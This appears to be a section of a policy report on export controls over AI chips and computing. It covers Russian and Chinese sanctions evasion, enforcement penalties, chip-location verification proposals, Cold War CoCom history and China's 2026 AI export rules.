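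### The specialists who left

Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year and not come back, roughly a tenth of the IT workforce. He added that 80 per cent of them still worked for Russian companies. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2023), the economist Johannes Wachs used profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to measure the departures. He found that 11.1 per cent of Russian developers had listed a new country by November 2022, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers in similar countries nearby. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

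The war and the fear of conscription probably drove more engineers out of Russia than any control on technology did. But sanctions also gave foreign companies a reason to close their Russian offices and move their staff, and made it harder for engineers in Moscow to work for Western customers.

### Controls since February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the US government announced two foreign direct product rules for Russia. One covers foreign-made goods that are on the American control list and were made with certain American technology or equipment. The other applies to Russian military buyers and covers nearly everything made that way, including ordinary electronics that need no licence elsewhere. BIS refuses most licence applications. The rules exempt exports from countries with similar controls of their own, such as Japan and the members of the European Union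 (EU).

The chip controls on China start at a performance threshold, but those on Russia also cover the cheap processors in household appliances. In 2023 the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain began publishing a common high-priority list, which had grown to 50 customs codes by early 2024. Investigators had found many of the listed goods in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones. The top tier contains four codes for integrated circuits, and lower tiers include computer processing units, chipmaking machines and computer-controlled machine tools. The list uses customs codes so that banks and customs officers in other countries don't need engineering knowledge to recognise a suspicious shipment.

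The controls also cover chipmaking machines, advanced photoresists and other listed materials, and Japan joined them in March 2022. These restrictions probably matter less than the ban on finished chips. Russian factories working at 90 nanometres or above can use older resists. China makes some of these, and Russia needs only small amounts. Machines are a harder problem for Russia. In 2025 a Russian research centre and a Belarusian toolmaker completed a lithography machine for 350-nanometre features, which leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s.

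Sanctions cover know-how and services as well as goods. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to Russia. That October, the EU banned its companies from providing AI and high-performance computing services to Russian customers.

### The EU's limits on intellectual property

The EU imposes its trade sanctions on Russia through Regulation 833/2014, which it adopted after Russia annexed Crimea and has amended repeatedly since 2022. Since 2023 the regulation has forbidden Europeans to sell, license or transfer intellectual property rights or trade secrets related to the goods they may not export to Russia. Without this ban, a German company that could not ship a machine to Russia might have licensed the design to a Russian factory.

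In June 2024 the EU added Article 5s, which bars its own trade mark office and its member states' patent and trade mark offices from accepting new applications from Russian citizens, residents or companies. The ban covers joint applications with non-Russians, but not applications from Russians who are also EU citizens or have an EU residence permit. It does not directly bind the European Patent Office, which is not an EU body.

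Article 5s can do little to slow Russian AI. Sber doesn't need a European patent to use its own invention in Moscow, and if it has none, European companies can copy the invention freely. The EU presented the measure as a response to Russia's treatment of European intellectual property owners.

### Patents without payment, imports without consent

Russian law, like that of many countries, lets the government authorise the use of a patented invention for defence, security or public health without the owner's consent. The owner used to receive 0.5 per cent of the revenue. On 6 March 2022 the government set the rate at zero for owners from "unfriendly" states, a group that includes the United States, Japan and every EU member.

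Foreign patents remain in force under the decree. A company needs the government's authorisation to use one without paying the owner, and the best-known authorisations concern medicines, such as the diabetes drug semaglutide. Russian courts have also continued to enforce some foreign rights. In March 2022 a court in Kirov refused to protect the trade marks of the British cartoon Peppa Pig because of Britain's "unfriendly actions", but an appeals court reversed the decision that June.

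Parallel imports, which are genuine goods imported without the brand owner's consent, matter more for computing. Russian law had let owners block them, but in March 2022 parliament allowed the government to suspend that right for chosen goods. The industry ministry's first list, published that spring, included products from Intel and Dell. A Russian trader could then buy a Dell server in a third country and sell it in Moscow without risking a lawsuit from Dell.

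These measures removed much of intellectual property law's power inside Russia. The EU can forbid a company to license a patent, but the Russian government can authorise its use anyway, and the patent office has already published the invention. The ban on sharing trade secrets still has force, because a Russian decree cannot reveal a production recipe that a Japanese company keeps in Japan. Free use of a patent on an AI chip also doesn't help a country that has no factory to make the chip. According to Kodik, server imports collapsed while parallel importing was still legal, which suggests that sellers, banks and governments outside Russia had become the obstacle.

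### What the trade data measure

Russia's chip imports dropped sharply in the spring of 2022 but recovered within months. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that they were worth about $2.5 billion in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the school's researchers and an international working group on sanctions, covers the wider set of goods that Russia needs for weapons. It reports that Russia imported $8.77 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the sanctions.

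Prices change the picture. In 2025 researchers at the Bank of Finland reported that Chinese exporters had raised their prices for controlled goods sold to Russia by an average of 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same goods sold elsewhere. The volume of goods is

quantity = value / price

so if every supplier had raised prices by 87 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in value would mean that Russia received 0.90 / 1.87, or 48 per cent, of the earlier quantity. This is only an illustration, since the price figure covers one country's exports and a slightly different period. But it shows how a control can halve supply while the value of trade hardly moves.

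Most of the goods came through China and Hong Kong, though Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were also important. Nikkei examined Russian customs records for large shipments of American chips between the invasion and the end of 2022, and found that 75 per cent came from mainland China or Hong Kong. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had jumped, especially exports of sanctioned goods. The extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia.

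These studies mainly concern weapons. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found at least 450 kinds of foreign component in 27 Russian weapons systems. Many were common parts that cost a few dollars each and were small enough for thousands to fit in a suitcase. Training a large AI model requires thousands of the world's most expensive processors, working together in one place for weeks. Russia could therefore recover its supply of missile parts without recovering its supply of AI chips. Customs codes do not distinguish the two well, because the code for processors covers both washing-machine controllers and AI chips.

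The best public evidence of diversion of AI hardware comes from Bloomberg, which reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. At eight AI processors per server, the shipments would have held 8,888 processors. If all of them were H100s in one cluster, they could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek V3 in under two weeks. The buyers were trading companies, so it is unclear who ended up with the servers or whether anyone connected them.

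Such hardware is also risky to own without the manufacturer's support. Kommersant notes that a fault can force a Russian company to replace the equipment, so the company has to buy spares in advance or risk losing part of its system.

### Whether the weakness is older than the sanctions

Russia was well behind in AI before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It had seven machines on the November 2021 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, compared with about 150 for the United States and 173 for China. In June 2022 Yandex released YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model trained for 65 days on 800 A100 GPUs. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, two years earlier. Parameter count is a crude measure of ability, but Russia was plausibly about two years behind at that time.

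If Gref is right that Russia now trails by about a year, the lag has shrunk under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. The most likely reason is that Chinese developers publish so much of their work. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra uses an attention method that DeepSeek invented and described in a paper, and T-Tech started from a finished Chinese model. A country that builds on published Chinese work can stay within months of China for as long as Chinese developers keep publishing, and the controls on Russia do not prevent this.

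The sanctions have probably still hindered Russian AI development somewhat. Sber might have built a larger cluster if it could have bought from Nvidia directly, and a shortage of chips also limits how many customers a model can serve. But Russia has other severe shortages, and free access to Nvidia's chips would not supply the electricity to run them. Gref estimates that the country falls short by up to 300 megawatts of new data-centre capacity a year, and the Moscow region was expected to add only 66 megawatts in 2026.

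The break-up of Yandex offers a rough comparison. In 2024 its Dutch parent sold the Russian business and kept several foreign ones, including Nebius, an AI cloud company with more than 1,000 staff, many of them former Yandex engineers. Nebius could buy Nvidia's newest chips, and in September 2025 it signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. Chips were only one of its advantages, since it also had Western customers, investors and electricity. Russia lost all of these along with the engineers, and ending the chip controls alone would not bring any of them back.

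## Detecting and punishing violations

A control is enforceable only if someone can detect a breach and attribute it to a person or company, the law can reach whoever did it, and the punishment outweighs what they gained. A government can learn of a banned sale too late to stop it. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported the shipments of Dell servers from India to Russia, about two months after the last one it had counted.

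| Breach | Can anyone see it? | Is it clear who did it? | Can the law reach them? | Does the penalty exceed the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen chip design | Sometimes, in computer logs; the owner still has the original | Often, if an employee copied the files | An employee in the United States, yes; a company in China, seldom | Doubtful: Linwei Ding got just under a year in prison |
| A distilled model | The developer sees suspicious traffic, but not what the customer trains | Only partly, because customers use false accounts | Doubtful; the law is unsettled and the companies are in China | No penalty so far |
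| A server rented to a restricted customer | With difficulty, because the chips never move | The operator knows who pays, but perhaps not who owns the customer | The chip supplier, usually; the customer, seldom | Unknown; the main rule dates from November 2026 |
| A lithography machine | Easily; there are few makers, and the machines need regular service | Yes, the maker knows its buyers | Only with allied help, which the Dutch government may refuse | Probably; the maker risks far more than one sale |
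| A drum of photoresist | With difficulty; a second factory can soon use it up | The supplier knows only the first buyer | Only if Japan restricts the sale | Perhaps, if the supplier stops serving the buyer |

AI chips are harder to police than lithography machines. A server is easy to trace when it leaves the factory, but it fits in a crate and can run without regular visits from the maker.

### How export enforcement works

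Exporters do most of the checking. They compare customers' names with government lists and look for signs that the goods might be diverted. In May 2025 BIS published new warning signs for AI chips. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* says BIS now expects much more from exporters and data-centre operators.

A licence can impose conditions, such as the laboratory tests and customer lists that BIS requires for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. These conditions have been little tested in practice. Eastland reports that Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under licence.

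Officials also make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer exists, has the goods and uses them as promised. BIS (2025) calls these checks a critical element of its work. BIS needs the cooperation of China's commerce ministry to make them there. A successful visit elsewhere proves only that the chips were there that day. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that the chip controls depend on someone being able to track a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so.

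If a check or a tip suggests a violation, BIS's special agents investigate, often with the FBI. The bureau has fewer than 200 of these agents, with about a dozen abroad, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState that draws on reports by The Atlantic and CBS News. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left the Commerce Department in 18 months, including experts on semiconductors and enforcement. Commerce also assigned some agents to protect its secretary, Howard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time. The department cited serious threats against him, and nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a case.

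The workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has grown along with its staff. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, which also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. For 2027 he wants $450 million, up from $235 million, and 1,077 positions. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* says the money would pay for 290 more agents and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to over 65.

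In April, Lutnick argued that new agents would bring in fines worth three to ten times their cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* gives total fines of $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, or about an eighth and 2.7 times the present enforcement budget of $122 million. The total depends on a few large cases. BIS imposed about $258 million in fines in the first six and a half months of the 2026 fiscal year, and all but about $6 million came from Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools. Fines are also a poor measure of success, since an agent who stops a shipment before it leaves may bring in none.

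### Corporate penalties

Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, sold its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology for years after the US government added the university to the Entity List in February 2015. The government believed that the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day. The company's employees in China kept selling to the university under another name, and the head of sales there told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Some employees also installed equipment on the university's campus.

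BIS (2025) valued Cadence's sales at $45.3 million. In July 2025, ten years after the listing, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in all, about three times the value of the sales. The government normally has five years to bring such a case, but Cadence had agreed to pause that time limit. A senior BIS official has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

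After the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, Applied Materials sent ion implanters to its own Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC without a licence. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. There were 56 shipments, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Applied Materials (2026) blamed a misunderstanding of the rules. BIS (2026) fined it $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. SMIC was not a party to the settlement and presumably still has the machines.

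| Company and year | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million | Over $140 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 2 |

A company that cares only about money will break the rules if

m > p × k

where m is its profit as a share of the sale, p is the chance of a penalty and k is the penalty as a multiple of the sale. If half the price is profit, a penalty of twice the sale deters only when the chance of punishment is above 25 per cent. At three times the sale, the figure is about 17 per cent. Even certain punishment at the GlobalFoundries rate would have left a normal profit intact. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called earlier penalties "anemic", but this one was low for a reason. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that had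 shipped wafers to what Manufacturing Dive describes as a SMIC subsidiary, had reported itself, and heavier fines would discourage other companies from doing so.

The formula leaves out prison, lost licences and damage to a company's reputation, which matter more to a large American business than to a trading company that can close after one sale. Higher fines will also punish some honest mistakes, especially since the government has cut back the training it offers exporters, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

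### How many AI chips have reached China illegally

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling in 2025. It found that smugglers had probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or a major source of supply. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia processors had entered China in the three months after the United States stopped sales of the weaker H20.

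The cases that have reached court vary greatly in size:

- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. On the same day, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers.
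- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One was a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

At about $30,000 a chip, the Texas case involved about 5,000 chips. The Texas and Florida cases together account for about 4 per cent of the think tank's central estimate for a single year. The Super Micro case could be far larger. At the price of the Dell servers that went to Russia, $2.5 billion would buy about 74,000 chips, but the real number is probably lower because newer servers cost more. If prosecutors prove their case, it will support the middle or upper part of the estimated range and suggest that a few large schemes account for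 much of the trade.

Investigations can take longer than China's lag in AI. The US government began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, in 2024. By the government's account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, although the Treasury and three other agencies had supported a listing. RedState cites a trade expert who thinks the listing's wording may still let Megaspeed obtain many types of AI chip. The Commerce Department's inspector general opened a review of BIS's oversight of advanced chips three days before the listing.

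### The servers attributed to Moonshot

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing documents filed with Beijing regulators, that Moonshot signed contracts in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The documents valued the servers at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). According to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*, that was roughly 350 per cent above the going rate in the United States.

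The documents also said the servers were in China, where supplying them without a licence would break US rules. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* says it is unclear whether anyone had one. Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy, and its name disappeared from them after Bloomberg asked it for comment. The change looks suspicious, but it may have corrected a genuine mistake.

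Even if the documents were right, the 32 servers would supply only a small part of Moonshot's computing power. At eight chips each, they would hold 256 B300s, which can do about as many calculations as 580 H200s. Bloomberg had reported in July that Moonshot used around 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, and its sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba called the report "completely groundless" but did not deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. Some Nvidia chips in China are legal, so the number alone is not evidence of smuggling.

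The valuation may be more informative than the quantity. If Moonshot's supplier had to pay four and a half times the American price, the controls had made the best chips scarce and expensive in China without keeping them out. But the valuation in the filing may not be the price anyone paid.

### Subsidiaries and the ownership rule

Because BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, an unlisted subsidiary can often buy what its parent on the Entity List cannot. The rule would cover foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds stakes together. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a business and another owns 20, the rule would cover the business and any foreign companies it owns outright.

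The rule depends on ownership, not control. A listed company with a 49 per cent stake and the right to appoint the board would not trigger it, although an exporter who knew about the arrangement should investigate further. American companies with listed owners are also exempt. Exporters would have to research their customers' owners, because no government list would name all the companies affected. Not knowing who owned a customer would not be a complete defence, as Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) points out, though it could reduce the penalty.

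On 9 November 2026, BIS extended its suspension of the rule to 10 January 2027. The restrictions will then return automatically unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Since the suspension is part of the trade truce with China, when they return may depend more on negotiations than on whether the rule works. The gap matters less for rented computing power, because the November rule on data centres covers any customer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

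The Affiliates Rule would not stop Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from using American AI services. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied such services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with suspected military ties, but that list mainly limits what the Pentagon can buy, and the Affiliates Rule is not based on it. Using a hosted model also does not generally require a licence.

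Each developer therefore decides whether to serve Chinese-owned companies outside mainland China. Google allows them to use its models in Singapore and Hong Kong if they do not distil them. OpenAI allows some in places where it says it can enforce its safeguards, and in June 2026 it suspended users connected to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, wherever they operate. A subsidiary that Anthropic refuses may still be able to use OpenAI's or Google's models, so one developer's stricter policy achieves little unless its competitors follow.

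### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters guard against diversion of the advanced chips they send abroad. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three main methods: periodic inspections, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and location checks by computer signal. The department could choose among them or approve others.

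A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server can be at most

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence unless someone has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may simply be busy.

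The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location for US government audits. The trade group's objection is therefore hard to defend, at least for these customers.

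The bill's weaker options would catch fewer violations. A company that knows when an inspection is coming can bring chips back for the day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise visits. She is a blogger without legal training, but her point is sound. She also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, exporters may have until the end of 2027. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the work to require only ten more employees.

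Location checks would help most with the first two conditions of enforcement. BIS would learn sooner that a chip had left its approved data centre and would know which customer to question. It might not learn where a chip that stopped responding had gone, and it would still have no power to recover one from a data centre in China. Checks required only for new exports would also miss chips already abroad, unless their owners installed the software.

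A location check also cannot identify who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia can pass every check while a Chinese developer trains a model on it. An operator would have to verify who owns its customers and monitor their work to catch that. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also divide the work among several providers. Meters built into the chips could count calculations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips another four years.

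## Substitution and retaliation by the controlled state

Even a control that nobody evades gives the rival a reason to adapt. The rival can find another foreign supplier, build a domestic one, or restrict something that the government imposing the control needs. Switching to another foreign supplier is quickest if one exists, while building a new domestic industry can take a decade. Retaliation doesn't replace what was cut off, but it can sometimes make the other government back down within weeks.

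Changing suppliers takes time even when it is legal. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on American companies that moved their purchases out of China during the 2018–19 trade war. They took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia, though they could choose from many factories. A Chinese foundry looking for immersion scanners has fewer options, since ASML and Nikon are the only foreign makers.

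Wang Minghui, a Chinese government researcher quoted in People's Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted*, says China is still vulnerable in core components, basic materials, high-end equipment and foundational software. Under a spring 2026 decree, officials must stockpile critical goods and fund research into replacements.

### Whether denial builds the rival's industry

Critics make a serious argument that the controls strengthen China's domestic suppliers. Subsidies can pay for a toolmaker's factory, but the controls gave Chinese toolmakers demanding customers, such as SMIC, that would otherwise have bought foreign machines. On this view, each restriction deprives China of good equipment for a few years and leaves it with an industry that no foreign government can disable.

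Supporters reply that China had already decided to become self-sufficient. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan in the first round. A year later, its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of producing 70 per cent of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. The United States did not put Huawei on the Entity List until 2019.

The controls therefore did not create the ambition, but critics can argue that they made it easier to achieve. In 2021, seven years after the fund began, factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about a sixth of the chips the country used, according to the research firm IC Insights. Chinese toolmakers have won most of their present share of the domestic market since then. The controls probably helped, although state spending also grew.

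Chinese substitution does not necessarily mean the controls backfired. If foreign companies would otherwise have kept selling to China, a Chinese machine of the same quality makes the country more self-reliant but no better equipped. The United States and its allies do, however, lose the option of cutting China off later. A government that expects the next few years to be decisive may sensibly use that option now, while one that expects a long contest has more reason to save it.

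How hard a machine is to build also seems to affect substitution more than how strictly foreign governments withhold it. China has never been able to buy an EUV scanner, yet it seems to have built only a prototype. Its toolmakers have done better in etching and deposition, where the machines are easier to make and imports never stopped completely.

### CoCom and Soviet computing

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc of listed weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses. The civilian list covered fast computers, chipmaking equipment and precise machine tools. Members raised the limits on computers as the technology improved, so the Soviet Union could legally buy weaker machines.

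Soviet computing fell further behind under these controls. The BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s, performed about a million operations a second, roughly a third of the speed of the American CDC 6600 from 1964. The Soviet bloc then decided to copy IBM's System/360, first delivered in 1965, and its first copies appeared in about 1972. The gap was larger for supercomputers. The Cray-1 came out in 1976, and the comparable Soviet vector machine, the Elektronika SSBIS, did not appear until around 1990.

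Historians generally blame the Soviet system more than the embargo for the country's lag in computing. Seymour Goodman, who studied Soviet computing during the Cold War, emphasised the planned economy. Managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they had little reason to stop work to install a computer. Manufacturers faced no competition and often left customers to maintain the machines themselves. In *Chip War* (2022), Chris Miller argues that copying foreign chips ensured the Soviet Union would stay behind, because the originals kept improving. He also points to the lack of a large consumer market.

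Neither historian quantifies the embargo's share of the blame. It must have had some effect, since Soviet agents went to great trouble to evade it. In 1983, for example, Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an advanced American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. The end of CoCom in 1994 does not show how much the controls had mattered, because by then the Russian economy had collapsed and chipmakers could not afford Western machines.

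China has competing private companies, customers around the world and a huge consumer electronics industry, so the size of the Soviet gap is a poor guide to how far similar controls would set China back. CoCom is better evidence for the claim that controls can add to a rival's existing weaknesses, and China has fewer of those weaknesses than the Soviet Union had.

### What economic studies find

Matteo Crosignani and colleagues studied how export controls affected American suppliers in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper. They used supply-chain records to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to the controls, and compared them with other companies. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks after the controls, an average loss of $857 million and a total loss of about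 $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under any controls. The paper found no sign that the suppliers made up for this with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The controls therefore withheld more from China than the law required, and cost American companies more. The paper does not measure how much the controls slowed the Chinese customers.

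*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, 2024) measures how often American and Chinese patents in each field cite one another, and counts a field as decoupling when these citations become rarer. Decoupling was associated with more patents in China but lower productivity and stock-market value among Chinese companies. It also tended to precede greater Chinese dependence on American technology, the opposite of what critics predict. But the data cover the first two decades of the century, before the broad chip controls of 2022, and citations can become rarer for reasons unrelated to policy.

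Patents can increase while productivity falls. Engineers who spend two years reinventing a part their company used to import may patent a new method, but the company's products are no better. Chinese local governments also paid companies to file patents until Beijing ordered an end to these subsidies in 2021. And a patent on an etching method does not show that a factory can use it on thousands of wafers with an acceptable yield.

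Research spending is a similarly limited measure of success. According to its own accounts, Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on research in 2021, up from 131.7 billion in 2019, even though its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. The increase shows that Huawei kept trying, but some of the extra money went on replacing things it could no longer buy.

The critics' argument also assumes that Chinese factories will learn a great deal from making more chips with Chinese tools. Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász and colleagues tested how foundries learn in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024). Their preliminary estimates suggest that foundries learn less from their own production than people commonly believe, and a good deal from abroad, partly through customers who work with several foundries. If so, cutting SMIC off from foreign customers and partners deprives it of learning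 that extra domestic orders may not replace.

### Announcement 48

China has begun to control its own AI exports too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that China bans or restricts. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

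Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main test for large models. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

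No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition. ChinaTalk counts four that meet the second, including Kimi K3. The third is much vaguer, because the draft does not name a ranking body and a model could qualify on a single narrow measure, such as how often people use it.

The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require licences for many trained on less sensitive "important data". It would restrict software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that the draft covers the design of AI chips that use 14-nanometre or finer processes or advanced packaging.

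Whether a developer needs a licence for a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users, according to answers published by 商务部:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | An export, but it can get an automatic licence |
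| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | It can get an automatic licence; weights already public are exempt |

The licensing rules are not yet final. The comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December. But since 16 October companies have had to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign user or letting a foreigner take control of its owner. They must state the recipient, destination, use and expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

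Registration has not stopped Chinese developers from releasing models. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account run by the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

For now, Announcement 48 adds little to the cost of Western controls. But licences that are now automatic may not stay that way, and the final rules could let Beijing hold back the most capable open-weight models. American companies that build products on free Chinese weights would then have to pay for an alternative. Russian developers would lose even more, because they rely on Chinese models to stay close to the frontier.

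### Penalties for obeying foreign controls

Two decrees that China published in April 2026 put pressure on the companies that carry out Western controls. Decree 835, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026), concerns foreign laws that apply to conduct outside the country that made them. If China's justice ministry publicly identifies a foreign measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption, but the decree mentions none for foreigners at this stage.

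Officials can put foreign companies that help enforce the measure on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and ban them from trading or investing there. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) notes that Chinese companies harmed by such compliance can also sue for damages.

Decree 834 allows China to investigate foreigners who disrupt its supply chains. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) warns that a company could be investigated for ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions. The decree also subjects the collection of supply-chain information in China to closer scrutiny. It does not ban ordinary checks on customers, but it makes mistakes in them riskier. American export enforcement relies on those checks, so it would weaken if the people making them became even slightly more cautious.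 Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China also imposed sanctions on six American organisations over the US restrictions on goods from Xinjiang. One was Altana, which sells software for tracing supply chains.

Suppose the MATCH Act passes and ASML stops servicing SMIC's scanners. If China's justice ministry had declared the Act improper, SMIC could sue ASML in a Chinese court, and officials could seize ASML's property in China. ASML would probably still obey the Act, since it makes about four-fifths of its sales outside China.

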